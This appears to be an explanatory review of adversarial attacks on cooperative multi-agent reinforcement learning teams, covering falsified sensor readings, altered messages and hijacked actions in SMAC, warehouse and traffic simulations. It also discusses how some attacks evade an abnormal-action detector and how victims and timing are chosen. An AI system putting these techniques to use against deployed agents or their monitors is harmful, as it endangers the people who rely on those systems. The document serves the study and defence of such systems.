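# Perturbed sensing, actions and gradients in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning: the threats, their detection and the defences

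## What is cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, and where can it be disturbed?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to maximise one shared reward. An agent is anything that senses and acts separately from the others, such as a robot, a traffic light controller or a unit in a computer game. As the agents act and the team collects reward, a learning algorithm adjusts each agent so that actions which brought more reward become more likely. Researchers have trained such teams, mostly in simulation, to fly groups of small drones, run traffic signals and hold the voltage of a power grid steady.

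A team of this kind can fail when one member's observations are false, when a member's actions are altered, or when the learning itself goes wrong. There has been less research on whether anyone would notice these problems than on how much harm they cause.

### The learning loop

*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) used a simulated warehouse in which four robots fetch requested shelves. Each robot sees only a square of the floor around it, between three and seven cells wide.

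The state of the warehouse at any moment is where every robot and shelf stands and which shelves are requested. Each robot senses only part of the state, its own square of floor, and this is its observation. Its policy, usually a neural network, turns what it has observed into an action, such as turning, driving forward or lifting a shelf. All four robots act at once, and their joint action leads to the next state. The team then receives a single reward, for example one point for each requested shelf that arrives, and the cycle repeats. The team return is the sum of the rewards over an episode.

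Because each agent sees only part of the environment, its policy normally uses the history of observations and actions, not just the latest observation. For example, a robot facing an empty aisle may need to recall that a teammate turned into it two steps ago.

### The formal model

The standard description of this loop is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a notation close to that of Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, it consists of

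$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, \gamma \rangle$$

where

- $I$ is the set of $n$ agents;
- $S$ is the set of states, and the first state $s_0$ comes from a probability distribution $b_0$;
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$, and $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$ is a joint action;
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
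- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, the same for every agent;
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive;
- $O(\mathbf{a}, s', \mathbf{o})$ is the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $\mathbf{o} = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after $\mathbf{a}$ has led to $s'$;
- $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ a point earned a hundred steps from now is worth about 0.37.

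Write $h_i$ for agent $i$'s history and $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ for the probability that its policy picks action $a_i$ given that history. The joint policy is the product $\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$, which expresses the fact that each agent decides alone. The aim of learning is a joint policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\big], \qquad r_t = R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t).$$

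The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all the randomness in the model: the starting state, the transitions $T$, the observations $O$ and any random choices the policies make. Because of this randomness, the same undisturbed team can get quite different returns in two episodes.

Finding the best joint policy exactly is infeasible for all but tiny problems. Amato calculates that an agent with two actions and two possible observations has $2^{32}$ deterministic policies over five steps, more than four billion, and the number of joint policies is the product of the agents' individual counts. Practitioners therefore use neural networks to approximate good policies. These networks share a weakness with those used in image recognition, where input changes too small for a person to see can alter the output.

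### Training together, acting alone

Most algorithms in the field use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, in a simulator or a laboratory, the algorithm can use any information, including the full state and the other agents' policies. After deployment, each agent must choose its actions using only its own history.

QMIX, described in full in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020), is a good example. Each agent has its own Q-network, which takes in the agent's current observation and last action and keeps a memory of earlier ones. For each action, the network outputs a Q-value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, which is roughly how good that action looks given the agent's history $h_i$ of observations and actions. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except that during training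 it occasionally acts at random to explore.

During training a further network, the mixing network, combines the agents' values into one estimate for the team, $Q_{tot}$. The algorithm compares this estimate with a target,

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}', s'),$$

that is, the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step. It then changes the parameters of all the networks so as to shrink the squared gap $(y - Q_{tot})^2$. The gradient of that gap flows back through the mixing network into each agent's Q-network, and in this way a single team reward teaches four robots.

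Separate execution is possible because the mixing network must satisfy $\partial Q_{tot} / \partial Q_i \geq 0$ for every agent, so a rise in one agent's value never lowers the team's. QMIX enforces this by keeping the mixing weights non-negative, and auxiliary networks set those weights from the full state. If each robot picks its own best action, the four choices together are also the best joint action according to $Q_{tot}$, so the mixing network is not needed after training.

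The constraint limits which value functions QMIX can represent. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 8 if both choose B, 2 if both choose A and 1 if they differ. Each agent's better choice depends on what the other chooses at the same time. Rashid and colleagues use this game as an example of a value function QMIX cannot represent, so learning can fall short even when nobody interferes.

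The more important consequence for security is that, after deployment, the robots have neither the mixing network nor the view of the whole warehouse that could have exposed a false sensor reading. A robot whose camera shows a blocked aisle cannot check the image against anything else unless the designers have added a channel to do so.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a widely used test for such algorithms. Each unit of a small army is a separate agent with a limited field of view, and the enemy army follows the game's built-in script. The agents earn reward for damage, kills and victory, and the measure of success is the share of battles won.

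### Points of entry

Something can go wrong at every station of the loop. The table goes round it in order, with the warehouse as the example.

| Point in the loop | What changes | In the warehouse | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors | An agent's observation; its policy stays as it was | A free aisle appears blocked | Training or execution |
| Messages | The content of a message, or an extra false one | A robot receives a wrong position for a teammate | Training or execution |
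| Actions | The action carried out, after the policy has chosen | "Left" becomes "right" at the motor | Training or execution |
| Surroundings | The state itself | A trolley stands where the robots never met one | Training or execution |
| Rewards | The signal from which the algorithm learns | A missed delivery scores a point | Training |
| Gradients | The updates to the policies' parameters | One robot sends a corrupted update | Training |

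A compromised agent is one whose observations, actions or learning messages have been altered. The table's rows on execution largely follow Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 57 papers selected from 350. They sort execution-time attacks into five types by the means of attack: altered observations, altered actions, altered messages, newly forged messages, and what they call natural adversarial examples, where an opponent uses only legal moves to steer the agents into situations they handle badly. This last type requires the least of the attacker, and they also rate it the least effective.

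The rows overlap. An observation attack works by leading an unchanged policy to a different action, so it can serve as an indirect action attack. A message often arrives as part of the observation. But a learned message may be a string of numbers that means nothing to a person, and Standen and colleagues point out that an attacker may then have no reason to keep the change small. At the time of their survey, they found only two papers on altered messages and two on forged ones.

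Gradients can be corrupted only if the training scheme sends updates between machines. *Trusted AI in Multi-agent Systems* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists the poisoning of data or model parameters among the risks of such schemes.

An execution-time attack targets a finished policy that cannot adapt, while a training-time attack shapes the policy itself, so the damage can remain after the attacker has left. It is not obvious which is worse. Andam and colleagues think deployed systems are arguably more exposed, since access to training is often hard to get. According to the abstract of *Model and Method*, a paper on training-time attacks, however, tests on deployed teams may exaggerate an attack's power because the learner never had a chance to anticipate the attacker.

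Disturbances can be accidental or deliberate. A dirty lens and a hacker can produce the same wrong reading, but only the hacker chooses the change for its effect. Distributed computing uses the term "Byzantine agent" for one that may send or do anything, through either malice or malfunction. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares the two kinds of disturbance. For observations, it uses random noise, a perturbation computed step by step from the policy's own gradients, and one produced by an attacker trained with reinforcement learning. For actions, it uses a random policy, a greedy worst-case policy and a learned one.

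Li and colleagues also distinguish robustness from resilience. Robustness is the return the team keeps earning during a disturbance. Resilience is the return it earns when it starts from a disturbed state after the disturbance has stopped. A robot team could keep making deliveries with noisy cameras but fail to clear a traffic jam that remains once the cameras work again, or the reverse.

The Dec-POMDP cannot represent an attacker, because all its agents share one reward. Standen and colleagues therefore use a partially observable stochastic game, in which each agent has its own reward, and add a function that replaces agent $i$'s observation $o_i$ with an altered $o'_i$, or its action $a_i$ with $a'_i$. Altering an observation does not change the true state. The robot chooses its action using false information, but the warehouse's next state depends on the action the robot actually takes.

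### Access and budget

A white-box attacker knows the policy's architecture and parameters. For each sensor reading, the attacker can therefore compute whether a slight rise or a slight fall pushes the network further from its original choice, and then shift every reading in the harmful direction. This calculation uses the gradient with respect to the readings, with the policy held fixed. Shifting the readings this way is different from attacking the policy gradient, which is taken with respect to the policy's parameters and used in learning.

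A black-box attacker cannot see the policy's parameters. It usually trains a substitute policy, either in the same environment or by imitating recorded pairs of observations and actions, in the hope that perturbations that fool the substitute will also fool the original. Andam and colleagues assume less access. One of their attackers sees only the observations of deployed agents and needs about 1,000 samples, compared with the millions they report for earlier methods. Another sees nothing and can only inject perturbations. Definitions of "black-box" vary between papers, so the term alone does not establish what the attacker could see.

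How much the attacker may alter is the perturbation budget. For observations the commonest limit is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon,$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the observation and $\epsilon$ the largest permitted change to any single reading. SMAC scales each feature by its maximum, so there $\epsilon = 0.1$ would allow an error of a tenth of that maximum in every reading at once. For actions, Li and colleagues mix two policies, $\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$: with probability $\epsilon$ the altered policy $\hat{\pi}$ decides. They compare a small budget spread over all agents ($\epsilon = 0.1$) with a larger one spent on a single agent ($\epsilon = 0.2$). Under the second arrangement one robot has, on average, every fifth move chosen by somebody else.

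The survey by Standen and colleagues adds tempo and scope to size as parts of the budget. Tempo is the steps at which the attack happens, and scope is the parts of the observation it alters. An attacker might make one large change when two robots meet in an aisle, or a slight change at every step.

Budgets also involve an assumption about detection. Andam and colleagues introduce $\epsilon$ to keep the change small enough to escape notice. In *Finding the Weakest Link*, a later paper on altered messages, Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026) assume that detectability depends on the size of the change, the tempo and the number of messages altered. Both papers treat these reasonable ideas as premises about the attacker, not as findings about detectors. A small $\epsilon$ limits the distance between two sets of readings, but it does not by itself show that a monitor would miss the difference or the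 behaviour that follows from it.

To check whether a budget is sensible, Andam and colleagues run random noise and a white-box attack at the same $\epsilon$. They reject budgets at which the noise does more harm, because the test would then no longer measure the attacker's skill.

### The claim that these failures are hard to detect

Zheng, Zhen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Secure Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name perturbed actions, false sensing of the environment and failed gradient-based optimisation as threats to multi-agent optimisation. They say these threats are particularly hard to detect in multi-agent deep reinforcement learning because the system is distributed and its rewards and states have random elements.

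The paper's argument consists of those two sentences. The first cites a study of attacks on communicating agents and a paper on smart grids, and the second has no citation. The paper then proposes a security framework but leaves testing it to future work.

An attack could plausibly be mistaken for bad luck, because chance enters the loop at several points and warehouse robots may perform poorly on some days without being attacked. Partial views make the two harder to tell apart. In SMAC, as Samvelyan and colleagues note, an agent cannot distinguish a teammate that is far away from one that is dead. However, someone who has recorded thousands of normal episodes knows how often a robot turns left at a given junction, and an attack that changes that frequency leaves statistical evidence. Whether there is enough evidence to detect the attack must depend on the attack budget and on what the monitor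 can see, and only experiments or proofs can settle that.

Zheng and colleagues divide the defence into four steps:

1. **Prevent.** Train the agents under noise or simulated attack, so that fewer disturbances lead to failure.
2. **Detect.** Establish that an attack is under way, and if possible of what type.
3. **Locate.** Work out when it began, which inputs or decisions it touched and how they led to the failure.
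4. **Mitigate.** Stop the learning process, filter out the false inputs or switch to another trained policy.

A warehouse operator has no reason to look for a robot with false camera readings until something raises an alarm, and cannot filter those readings until they know which robot has them. If detection fails, the only defence left is the training done beforehand.

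## How can false sensing of one agent defeat a team?

A small error in one reading can change an agent's action. Suppose a unit in a SMAC battle can either attack or retreat. Its Q-network values attacking at 0.95 and retreating at 0.90, so the unit attacks. Suppose also that the value of attacking rises and falls one for one with the unit's reading of its nearest teammate's health, while the value of retreating does not depend on that reading. An adversary who lowers the reading by 0.06 reduces the value of attacking to 0.89, so the unit retreats and leaves its teammate to fight alone, even though the teammate's health has not changed.

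An attacker can also spread the change over many readings. Write $g_k$ for the rate at which the lead of "attack" over "retreat" changes with reading $k$. For small changes, an attacker who may shift every reading by at most $\epsilon$ can cut the lead by up to

$$\epsilon \sum_k |g_k|.$$

With 96 readings at a rate of 0.05 each, the rates sum to 4.8, so an error of just over 0.01 in every reading erases the lead of 0.05. Changing a reading that affects both values equally doesn't help the attacker. If the unit's own health counted equally towards attacking and retreating, lowering it by 0.06 would leave attacking at 0.89 and retreating at 0.84, and the unit would still attack.

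### Why a wrong action may do no harm

If the Q-values in this example are accurate, the mistake reduces the team's expected return by only 0.05, the difference between the two actions' Q-values. An agent is easiest to fool when two actions look almost equally good, which is also when a mistake matters least. To do serious damage, an attacker must therefore cause either a mistake that the agent is normally far from making or a long run of small ones.

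Traffic experiments by Standen and colleagues, part of their later work on altered messages, show that changing an agent's action may barely affect the team's reward. Up to 20 simulated cars follow routes through four intersections, and each car can only stop or go. The attacker falsifies the messages reaching one car at a time, in about a quarter of the steps. With one rule for choosing the car and the moment, the attack changed the car's action every time, but the reward fell only from −28.2 to −29.1. With another, it changed the action 99% of the time, and the reward fell to −169.8 as collisions rose from 0.14 to 13.55 per episode. Each car has only one wrong action available, so most of the difference must lie in which cars the attacker picked and when, since a needless start at a busy junction can cause a crash, while a needless stop on an empty road only delays the car briefly.

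The gradient-based observation attack that Li and colleagues tested is greedy. At each step it pushes the policy as far as it can from its normal behaviour, for example by maximising the KL divergence between the two, whether or not the change hurts the team. Their learned attack is instead trained to cause the most harm over the whole episode.

### The first attack on a cooperative team

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) designed what they believed to be the first attack on a cooperative team. They falsified the readings of one unit, chosen in advance, in a five-unit QMIX team in SMAC.

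The paper lists three obstacles to such an attack. First, the mixing network is a poor guide to what hurts the team. It learned from agents that always take their best action, so its estimates are unreliable when one of them misbehaves. Its calculation also includes a maximum, which has no usable gradient. Second, it is not enough to fool the agent often, because only some wrong actions reduce the long-term reward. Third, the observation has only 96 features, far fewer than an image has pixels, which limits the ways to disturb it.

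Their attack has two stages. In the first, they work out which wrong action the victim should be led to take. They freeze the policies of the four teammates, so that the teammates become part of the victim's environment, and train a substitute policy for the victim that minimises the team return. In the second stage, they search for false readings that lead the victim's real policy to choose that action. Li and colleagues point out, about a similar method for single agents, that this split makes learning easier because an action usually has far fewer dimensions than an observation. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar two-stage attack that raises safety costs while keeping the predicted reward high.

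Lin and colleagues tested the first stage alone by controlling the victim directly and playing 500 battles with each way of choosing its actions.

| How the attacker chose the victim's actions | Average reward | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20.00 | 99.80% |
| At random | 11.10 | 3.40% |
| Lowest team value according to the mixing network | 10.58 | 1.41% |
| Lowest value according to the victim's own Q-network | 10.52 | 1.00% |
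| Learned harmful policy | 9.39 | 0% |
| Learned harmful policy, limited to reachable actions | 9.35 | 0% |

When the victim took its lowest-valued actions, it walked out of the enemy's sight and hid, alive, while its team lost. Under the learned policies, it also hid at first, but once its team was nearly beaten, it went towards the enemy and got itself killed. Sometimes it lured teammates along.

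The last row of the table includes a penalty for target actions whose Q-value is far below that of the victim's preferred action. Such actions are hard to induce with false readings, and the team can lose even if the victim does not make the worst possible move at every step.

In the second stage, Lin and colleagues found that changing a single feature, such as the victim's health, often raised or lowered the values of all actions at once. They therefore change two features at a time, choosing the pair that best raises the target action's value while lowering the others. The search starts with small steps and enlarges them only if the target action still does not have the highest value.

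With both stages together, the team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0% and its reward from 20 to 9.4. (The 98.9% is from the abstract; the paper's table has 99.80%.) False readings lowered the reward by 10.62, almost as much as the 10.65 from controlling the victim directly.

When one unit acts at random, the team already wins only 3.4% of its battles (row for random actions), so most of the drop in win rate comes from the five-unit team losing one useful member. The learned policy accounts for only the last few percentage points of the drop.

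Simple gradient noise harmed the team less than random actions did. The fast gradient sign method, which shifts every reading by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction in a single step, left the team winning 28.7% of its battles. A repeated version that pushed the victim towards its lowest-valued action cut this to 7.33%, still above 3.4%. A tester who tried only the one-step method would have judged this team much more robust than it was. Misleading gradients are a general hazard in such tests.

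Whether the successful perturbations were small is debatable. The absolute changes added up to 8.3 on average across 96 features, each ranging from −1 to 1. That is less than 0.09 per feature, but also enough to move four features from one end of their range to the other. When Lin and colleagues fixed the step size at 0.1, the perturbations usually could not make the victim take the learned harmful actions, and the team still won over 80% of its battles. At the same step size, targeting the victim's lowest-valued action instead cut the team's win rate to 2%.

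### Continuous actions

In SMAC, an attacker can pick a wrong action from a short list. A robot joint has no such list because it accepts any torque within a range. In *Attacking c-MARL More Effectively*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) have the attacker choose a bad outcome instead of a bad action.

They first train a neural network $f$ to predict the next state from the current state and the joint action, using a million recorded transitions, some from the trained team and some from random behaviour. They also fix a failure state $s_{fail}$, such as a walking robot whose height is zero. Then, at every step, they look for the false reading that should take the team closest to failure:

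$$\min_{\delta_i} \; d\big(f(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t),\, s_{fail}\big), \qquad a_i = \pi_i(o_i + \delta_i), \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \leq \epsilon,$$

where $d$ measures distance between states and $i$ is the victim. The attacker computes what the victim would do with each candidate reading, predicts where the team would end up and adjusts the reading by gradient descent. The prediction covers only one step, and the failure state gives the sequence of steps its direction.

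An expert can specify the failure state, but Pham and colleagues also took it from the data, using the state that followed the lowest-reward transition. On the simulated robots, this worked as well as the expert's choice or better, so an attacker may not need to understand the task.

Most of their tests use simulated robots whose joints they divide among several agents. In the Ant task, each leg of a four-legged robot is an agent with two joints. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the drop in reward from falsifying one leg's readings was 66% larger than the drop from an adapted version of Lin and colleagues' attack. It was also about six times the drop from Gaussian noise and nine times the drop from uniform noise. In one recorded episode, the robot flipped over after 440 steps.

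The attack worked about as well with a less accurate prediction network as with the best one. Pham and colleagues trained the less accurate network on a fifth of the data, in a single pass. Its test error was 0.79, compared with 0.33 for the best network and 1.24 before any training.

An attack can also learn which agent to target at each step. On a running robot with six joints, each acting as an agent, this reduced the reward by 33% more than attacking fixed joints and 80% more than attacking random ones. Random selection usually did less harm than always attacking the most damaging fixed target.

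The legs of one body are an unusual team because one stumbling leg brings down all the others. Pham and colleagues had less success in a task with separate agents, where attacking two agents at once did only slightly more harm than random noise. The attack did clearly more harm than noise only when it targeted three agents.

### Attackers who cannot see the policy

Andam and colleagues study attackers that see either the observations of deployed agents or nothing at all. Their attacks exploit teammates' need to agree about the world. If two units must shoot at the weakest enemy and each sees a different enemy as the weakest, they split their fire.

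The attacker with access to observations starts by recording, for 5,000 steps in the main experiments. It then trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from those of all the others, $o_{-i}$. The average error over the $n$ agents,

$$J(\mathbf{o}) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \big( f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i \big)^2,$$

is low as long as the agents' views are consistent. During the attack, the perturbations at each step are the ones that raise this error most within the budget. No policy, action or reward enters the calculation. But a monitor with the same view of all the observations could train the same network and raise an alarm when the error jumps.

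The attacker who sees nothing shifts every reading of every agent up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, in a fixed pattern. Andam and colleagues take the signs from the rows of Hadamard matrices, which puts the changes to any two agents at right angles, so the agents do not drift in a common direction. With four readings, for instance, one agent gets $(+,+,+,+)$ and another $(+,-,+,-)$, and the products of the signs in each position sum to zero.

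The tests of both attacks covered 22 tasks: ten in which agents forage for food on a grid, six in the warehouse and six in SMAC. The observation-based attack lowered returns in all three groups. Returns fell fastest in foraging tasks where every agent must act on a piece of food at the same moment to collect it. The fixed pattern did at least as well as the observation-based attack where agents could see very little, as in the warehouse with a view three cells wide, probably because observations that barely overlap give the prediction network little to learn from. But in three of the six SMAC battles, the fixed pattern was not clearly better than random noise.

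These attacks normally falsify every agent's readings. When Andam and colleagues attacked only some agents, the observation-based version generally kept its effect as long as it reached at least half the team. The choice of agents also mattered. When they used the prediction network to find the agents whose observations the others predicted best, and applied the fixed pattern to those instead of to random ones, returns fell by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 in the warehouse and SMAC. Their work shows that an attacker can do harm with very little information, but it is weaker evidence that falsifying one agent's readings is enough.

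### A different victim at every step

*Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents AdapAM, an attack that targets one agent at a time but can change its target from step to step. One network chooses the target based on the state, and a second chooses the action that the attack will try to make that agent take. The two networks are trained together by reinforcement learning, and their reward is the negative of the team's reward.

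Chen and colleagues find suitable false readings without the real policy's parameters by training proxy agents. The proxies learn to imitate recorded pairs of observations and actions until another network can no longer distinguish the imitations from the recordings. The attacker then searches for the smallest change to the observation that makes the proxy choose the target action.

They compared AdapAM with four other attacks in eight environments, four of them in SMAC. In two battles with fewer than ten units on the team, AdapAM cut the win rate from 100% to 0%. The same teams still won 25% and 32% of the time under their implementation of Lin and colleagues' attack, which has a fixed victim, and 17% and 25% under an attack that directly controlled the actions of one fixed agent. In these battles, choosing the right agent at the right time therefore did more damage than completely controlling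 the same agent throughout.

Larger teams were more robust, presumably because one agent's mistakes matter less when it has more teammates. With 27 units, the win rate fell from 94% to 28% under AdapAM and to 23% under an attack that perturbed every agent.

Chen and colleagues also measured how noticeable the attacks were. AdapAM's largest change to any reading averaged between 0.10 and 0.19, depending on the environment, compared with 0.31 to 0.40 for the attack on all agents. They then tested an existing detector of abnormal actions using the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored between 0.36 and 0.71 against AdapAM and between 0.82 and 0.92 against the attack on all agents. AdapAM was the hardest of the five attacks to detect in every environment, though the detector was still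 moderately effective against it where the score reached 0.71.

### What the attackers still need

Later attackers need less knowledge of the policy, but most of them make up for it with wider access elsewhere.

| Attack | What the attacker must know or see | Whose readings the attacker must be able to change |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | The victim's parameters and observations; practice games with the real team | One fixed agent |
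| Pham and colleagues | Parameters, states and a large record of transitions | One fixed agent, or any agent if the victim varies |
| Andam and colleagues, with observations | Observations of several agents | All agents, or about half |
| Andam and colleagues, without access | The number and scale of the readings | All agents in most tests |
| Chen and colleagues | The full state, the team reward, and recorded observations and actions | Any agent, at any step |

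Chen and colleagues describe their setting as strictly black-box, but they assume that the attacker can fully control the chosen agent's actions during training. The network that selects victims also takes the full state as its input, which is more than any robot in the team can see. Although the attack targets "one agent at a time", the attacker needs access to every agent because any of them could be the next victim. Lin and colleagues assume that only one machine is compromised, which is a more modest requirement, but their attacker needs the victim's parameters.

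Pham and colleagues criticise the earlier attack because training a harmful policy may require control of all the agents. But part of their own data comes from a team acting at random, and an outsider could hardly make someone else's robots do that.

All four groups assume that the attacker can insert precise numbers between the sensor and the policy. Andam and colleagues acknowledge that their attacker must somehow be present in the system, even when it observes nothing. Chen and colleagues suggest a patch on an agent's camera as a physical route, but a patch stays the same, while their method calculates a new perturbation at every step. False readings may also be physically impossible. Lin and colleagues treated every SMAC feature as continuous, although some are discrete. They found no major difference when they perturbed only the continuous features, so this simplification does not explain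 their result.

### False messages

An agent can receive false information through its teammates' messages as well as its own sensors. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks On Multi-Agent Communication*, studied this without reinforcement learning, in shared perception, where vehicles send each other features extracted from their sensor data and use the pooled features to detect objects. A single falsified message could severely degrade detection, but the harm shrank as the number of honest vehicles grew, much as large SMAC teams withstood the loss of one unit. Attacks prepared on a substitute network were weak. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Hijacking Robot Teams Through Adversarial Communication*, made black-box attacks on the communication of robots whose policies were trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning.

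Standen and colleagues ask which messages an attacker should alter, to which agent, and when. Their attacker knows the policies' parameters. For each message, it computes how strongly a small change would affect a measure of the attack's success, and it alters the messages with the largest effect. It targets the agent for which the sum of these effects is largest, and attacks only at steps where that sum exceeds a threshold.

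The choice of success measure strongly affected how much damage the attack did. The usual measure rewards any departure from the agent's preferred action. Standen and colleagues also tried one that targets the action the agent rates worst, and one that weights each action by how bad the agent rates it. In the traffic task with four intersections, attacks in a quarter of the steps brought the reward to −31.1 with the usual measure and −169.8 with the weighted one.

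The case of two actions suggests why. If $p$ is the probability the policy gives its preferred action, the gradient of the usual measure is proportional to $1 - p$, and the gradients of the other two are proportional to $p$. The attacker targets cars where the gradient is large, so with the usual measure it picks undecided cars, for which either action will do. With the other measures it picks cars that are sure of what to do, for which the opposite action is likely to be disastrous.

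The choice of messages made less difference. In the same traffic test, altering random messages rather than top-ranked ones still brought the reward to −164.2. Ranking the messages helped the attack more in a game where three hunters chase six prey and can move diagonally. With attacks in three-quarters of the steps, the reward fell from 35.6 to 20.8 with random messages and to 17.1 with ranked ones. The tests did not vary the choice of agent and the choice of moment separately, so they do not show which matters more.

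The new methods were the most damaging in half of the 30 combinations of task, communication method and attack rate, where they improved on earlier attacks by 42% on average. Attacking more often did not always do more damage. In the large traffic task, the weighted attack lowered the reward to −210.6 when it struck in half the steps, but only to −190.4 when it struck in three-quarters of them.

Some attacks helped the team. In a navigation game, the reward rose from 1.56 to about 2 when the attacker intervened in a quarter of the steps. Standen and colleagues conclude that the team had learned a mediocre policy and that the forced mistakes made it depart from that policy. If a team already played optimally, no change of action could raise its expected reward.

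The damage also depended heavily on how the agents communicated. The figures above are for teams whose members send each other their full observations. Standen and colleagues ran the same attacks on teams trained with RIAL, in which agents learn to send one of four short messages, and most of the attacks had little effect. In the large traffic task, the worst attack on these teams lowered the reward from −25.8 to −32.8, while the worst attack on the teams that shared observations lowered it to −261.1.

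Part of this robustness may come from the attacker's limited budget. A RIAL message is a pair of numbers, each either 1 or −1, so any two different messages are at least 2 apart. The attacker could move a message by at most 1, so it could turn $(1, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, which no honest agent sends, but not into another valid message. An attacker able to swap one valid message for another would be a harder test.

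## How do perturbed actions spread through a team?

An attacker can also replace an agent's action after its policy has chosen it, either by altering single commands or by taking over the whole robot, while leaving readings and messages unchanged. The other robots' sensors still measure the situation correctly, but it was created by a robot that no longer behaves as it did in training.

Write $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ for the actions of everyone except agent $i$. If the policies choose $(a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$ and the attacker substitutes $a'_i$, the environment responds to the actions it receives:

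$$s' \sim T\big(s, (a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}), \cdot\big), \qquad r = R\big(s, (a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\big).$$

The new state $s'$ determines what the teammates observe next, so one altered action can change what they do from the following step onwards.

### One learner against a fixed team

Finding the best policies for a whole team is very hard, but finding the worst behaviour for one member is much easier if the others no longer learn. Teammates with fixed policies become part of the attacker's environment, as in Lin and colleagues' attack on a SMAC unit. They still react to what happens, but their policies don't change.

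Let $x = (s, \mathbf{h}_{-i})$ combine the true state with the teammates' histories, which matter because the teammates act on them. If $P$ is the probability of reaching the next such situation $x'$, the attacker faces the transition rule

$$\hat{T}(x, a'_i, x') = \sum_{\mathbf{a}_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(\mathbf{a}_{-i} \mid \mathbf{h}_{-i}) \, P(x' \mid x, a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i}),$$

and its reward is the negative of the team's. Only one decision-maker remains, so any standard single-agent algorithm applies. An attacker who sees only the compromised agent's observations has a harder problem, but still one with a single learner.

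Liu, McCalmon and colleagues note in *Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that further training can't introduce faults. Freezing the model also gives the attacker a fixed target. If the teammates kept learning, the attacker's environment would change during the attack and the reduction would fail.

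Choosing which agents to attack, and when, makes the attacker's search larger. With $N$ agents and $L$ steps, there are $2^{L \times N}$ ways to attack or spare each agent at each step, or about a billion for three agents and ten steps.

### Direct loss and influence

Suppose a team of four succeeds if at least three members choose correctly, and each errs independently 10% of the time. The team succeeds if all four are right or exactly one is wrong:

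$$0.9^4 + 4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9^3 = 0.948.$$

If an attacker makes one agent always wrong, the other three must all be right for the team to succeed, and the probability of success falls to $0.9^3 = 0.729$. If that agent's behaviour also confuses its teammates and raises their error rate from 10% to 30%, the probability falls to $0.7^3 = 0.343$.

The first drop, of 0.219, is the direct loss of a useful team member. The second, of 0.386, comes from influence on the others. Influence can also help the team. If the three remaining agents responded to the failure by acting more carefully, and their error rate fell to 5%, the team would succeed with probability 0.857 and recover more than half of the direct loss.

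The two effects cannot be separated from the total fall in performance alone. It helps to compare the attacked team with one in which the agent is switched off, though the comparison is imperfect because a missing member may confuse the others too. Still, an attack that does no more harm than switching the agent off gives little evidence of skilled manipulation.

### The compromised agent

Liu and colleagues tested four ways of controlling one agent in three environments. In cooperative navigation, three agents try to cover three landmarks. In physical deception, two agents try to reach one of two landmarks without revealing to an opponent which one is the target. In the SMAC battle 3m, each side has three marines. The researchers trained the marines with QMIX and the other teams with MADDPG, which gives each agent an actor that picks its actions and a critic that uses information about all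 agents to estimate the value of those actions during training.

The first attack replaces the agent's actions at random moments. The second, called strategically timed, replaces them when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. The third uses counterfactual reasoning to choose the actions that would most change the teammates' behaviour, measured by the KL divergence between their action probabilities with and without the attack. The fourth uses the single-learner reduction to train an attacker to minimise the team's reward.

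The table gives results for an attacker with access to the policies, first with a quarter of the agent's actions altered and then with all of them.

| Attack on one agent | Landmarks covered | Distance from target | Battles won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.61 | 0.163 | 95.5% |
| Random moments | 1.31, then 0.50 | 0.225, then 0.540 | 32%, then 0% |
| Strategically timed | 1.31, then 0.56 | 0.418, then 0.688 | 18%, then 0% |
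| Counterfactual | 1.01, then 0.49 | 0.196, then 0.427 | 19%, then 0% |
| Reward-minimising | 1.10, then 0.57 | 0.188, then 0.423 | 21%, then 0% |

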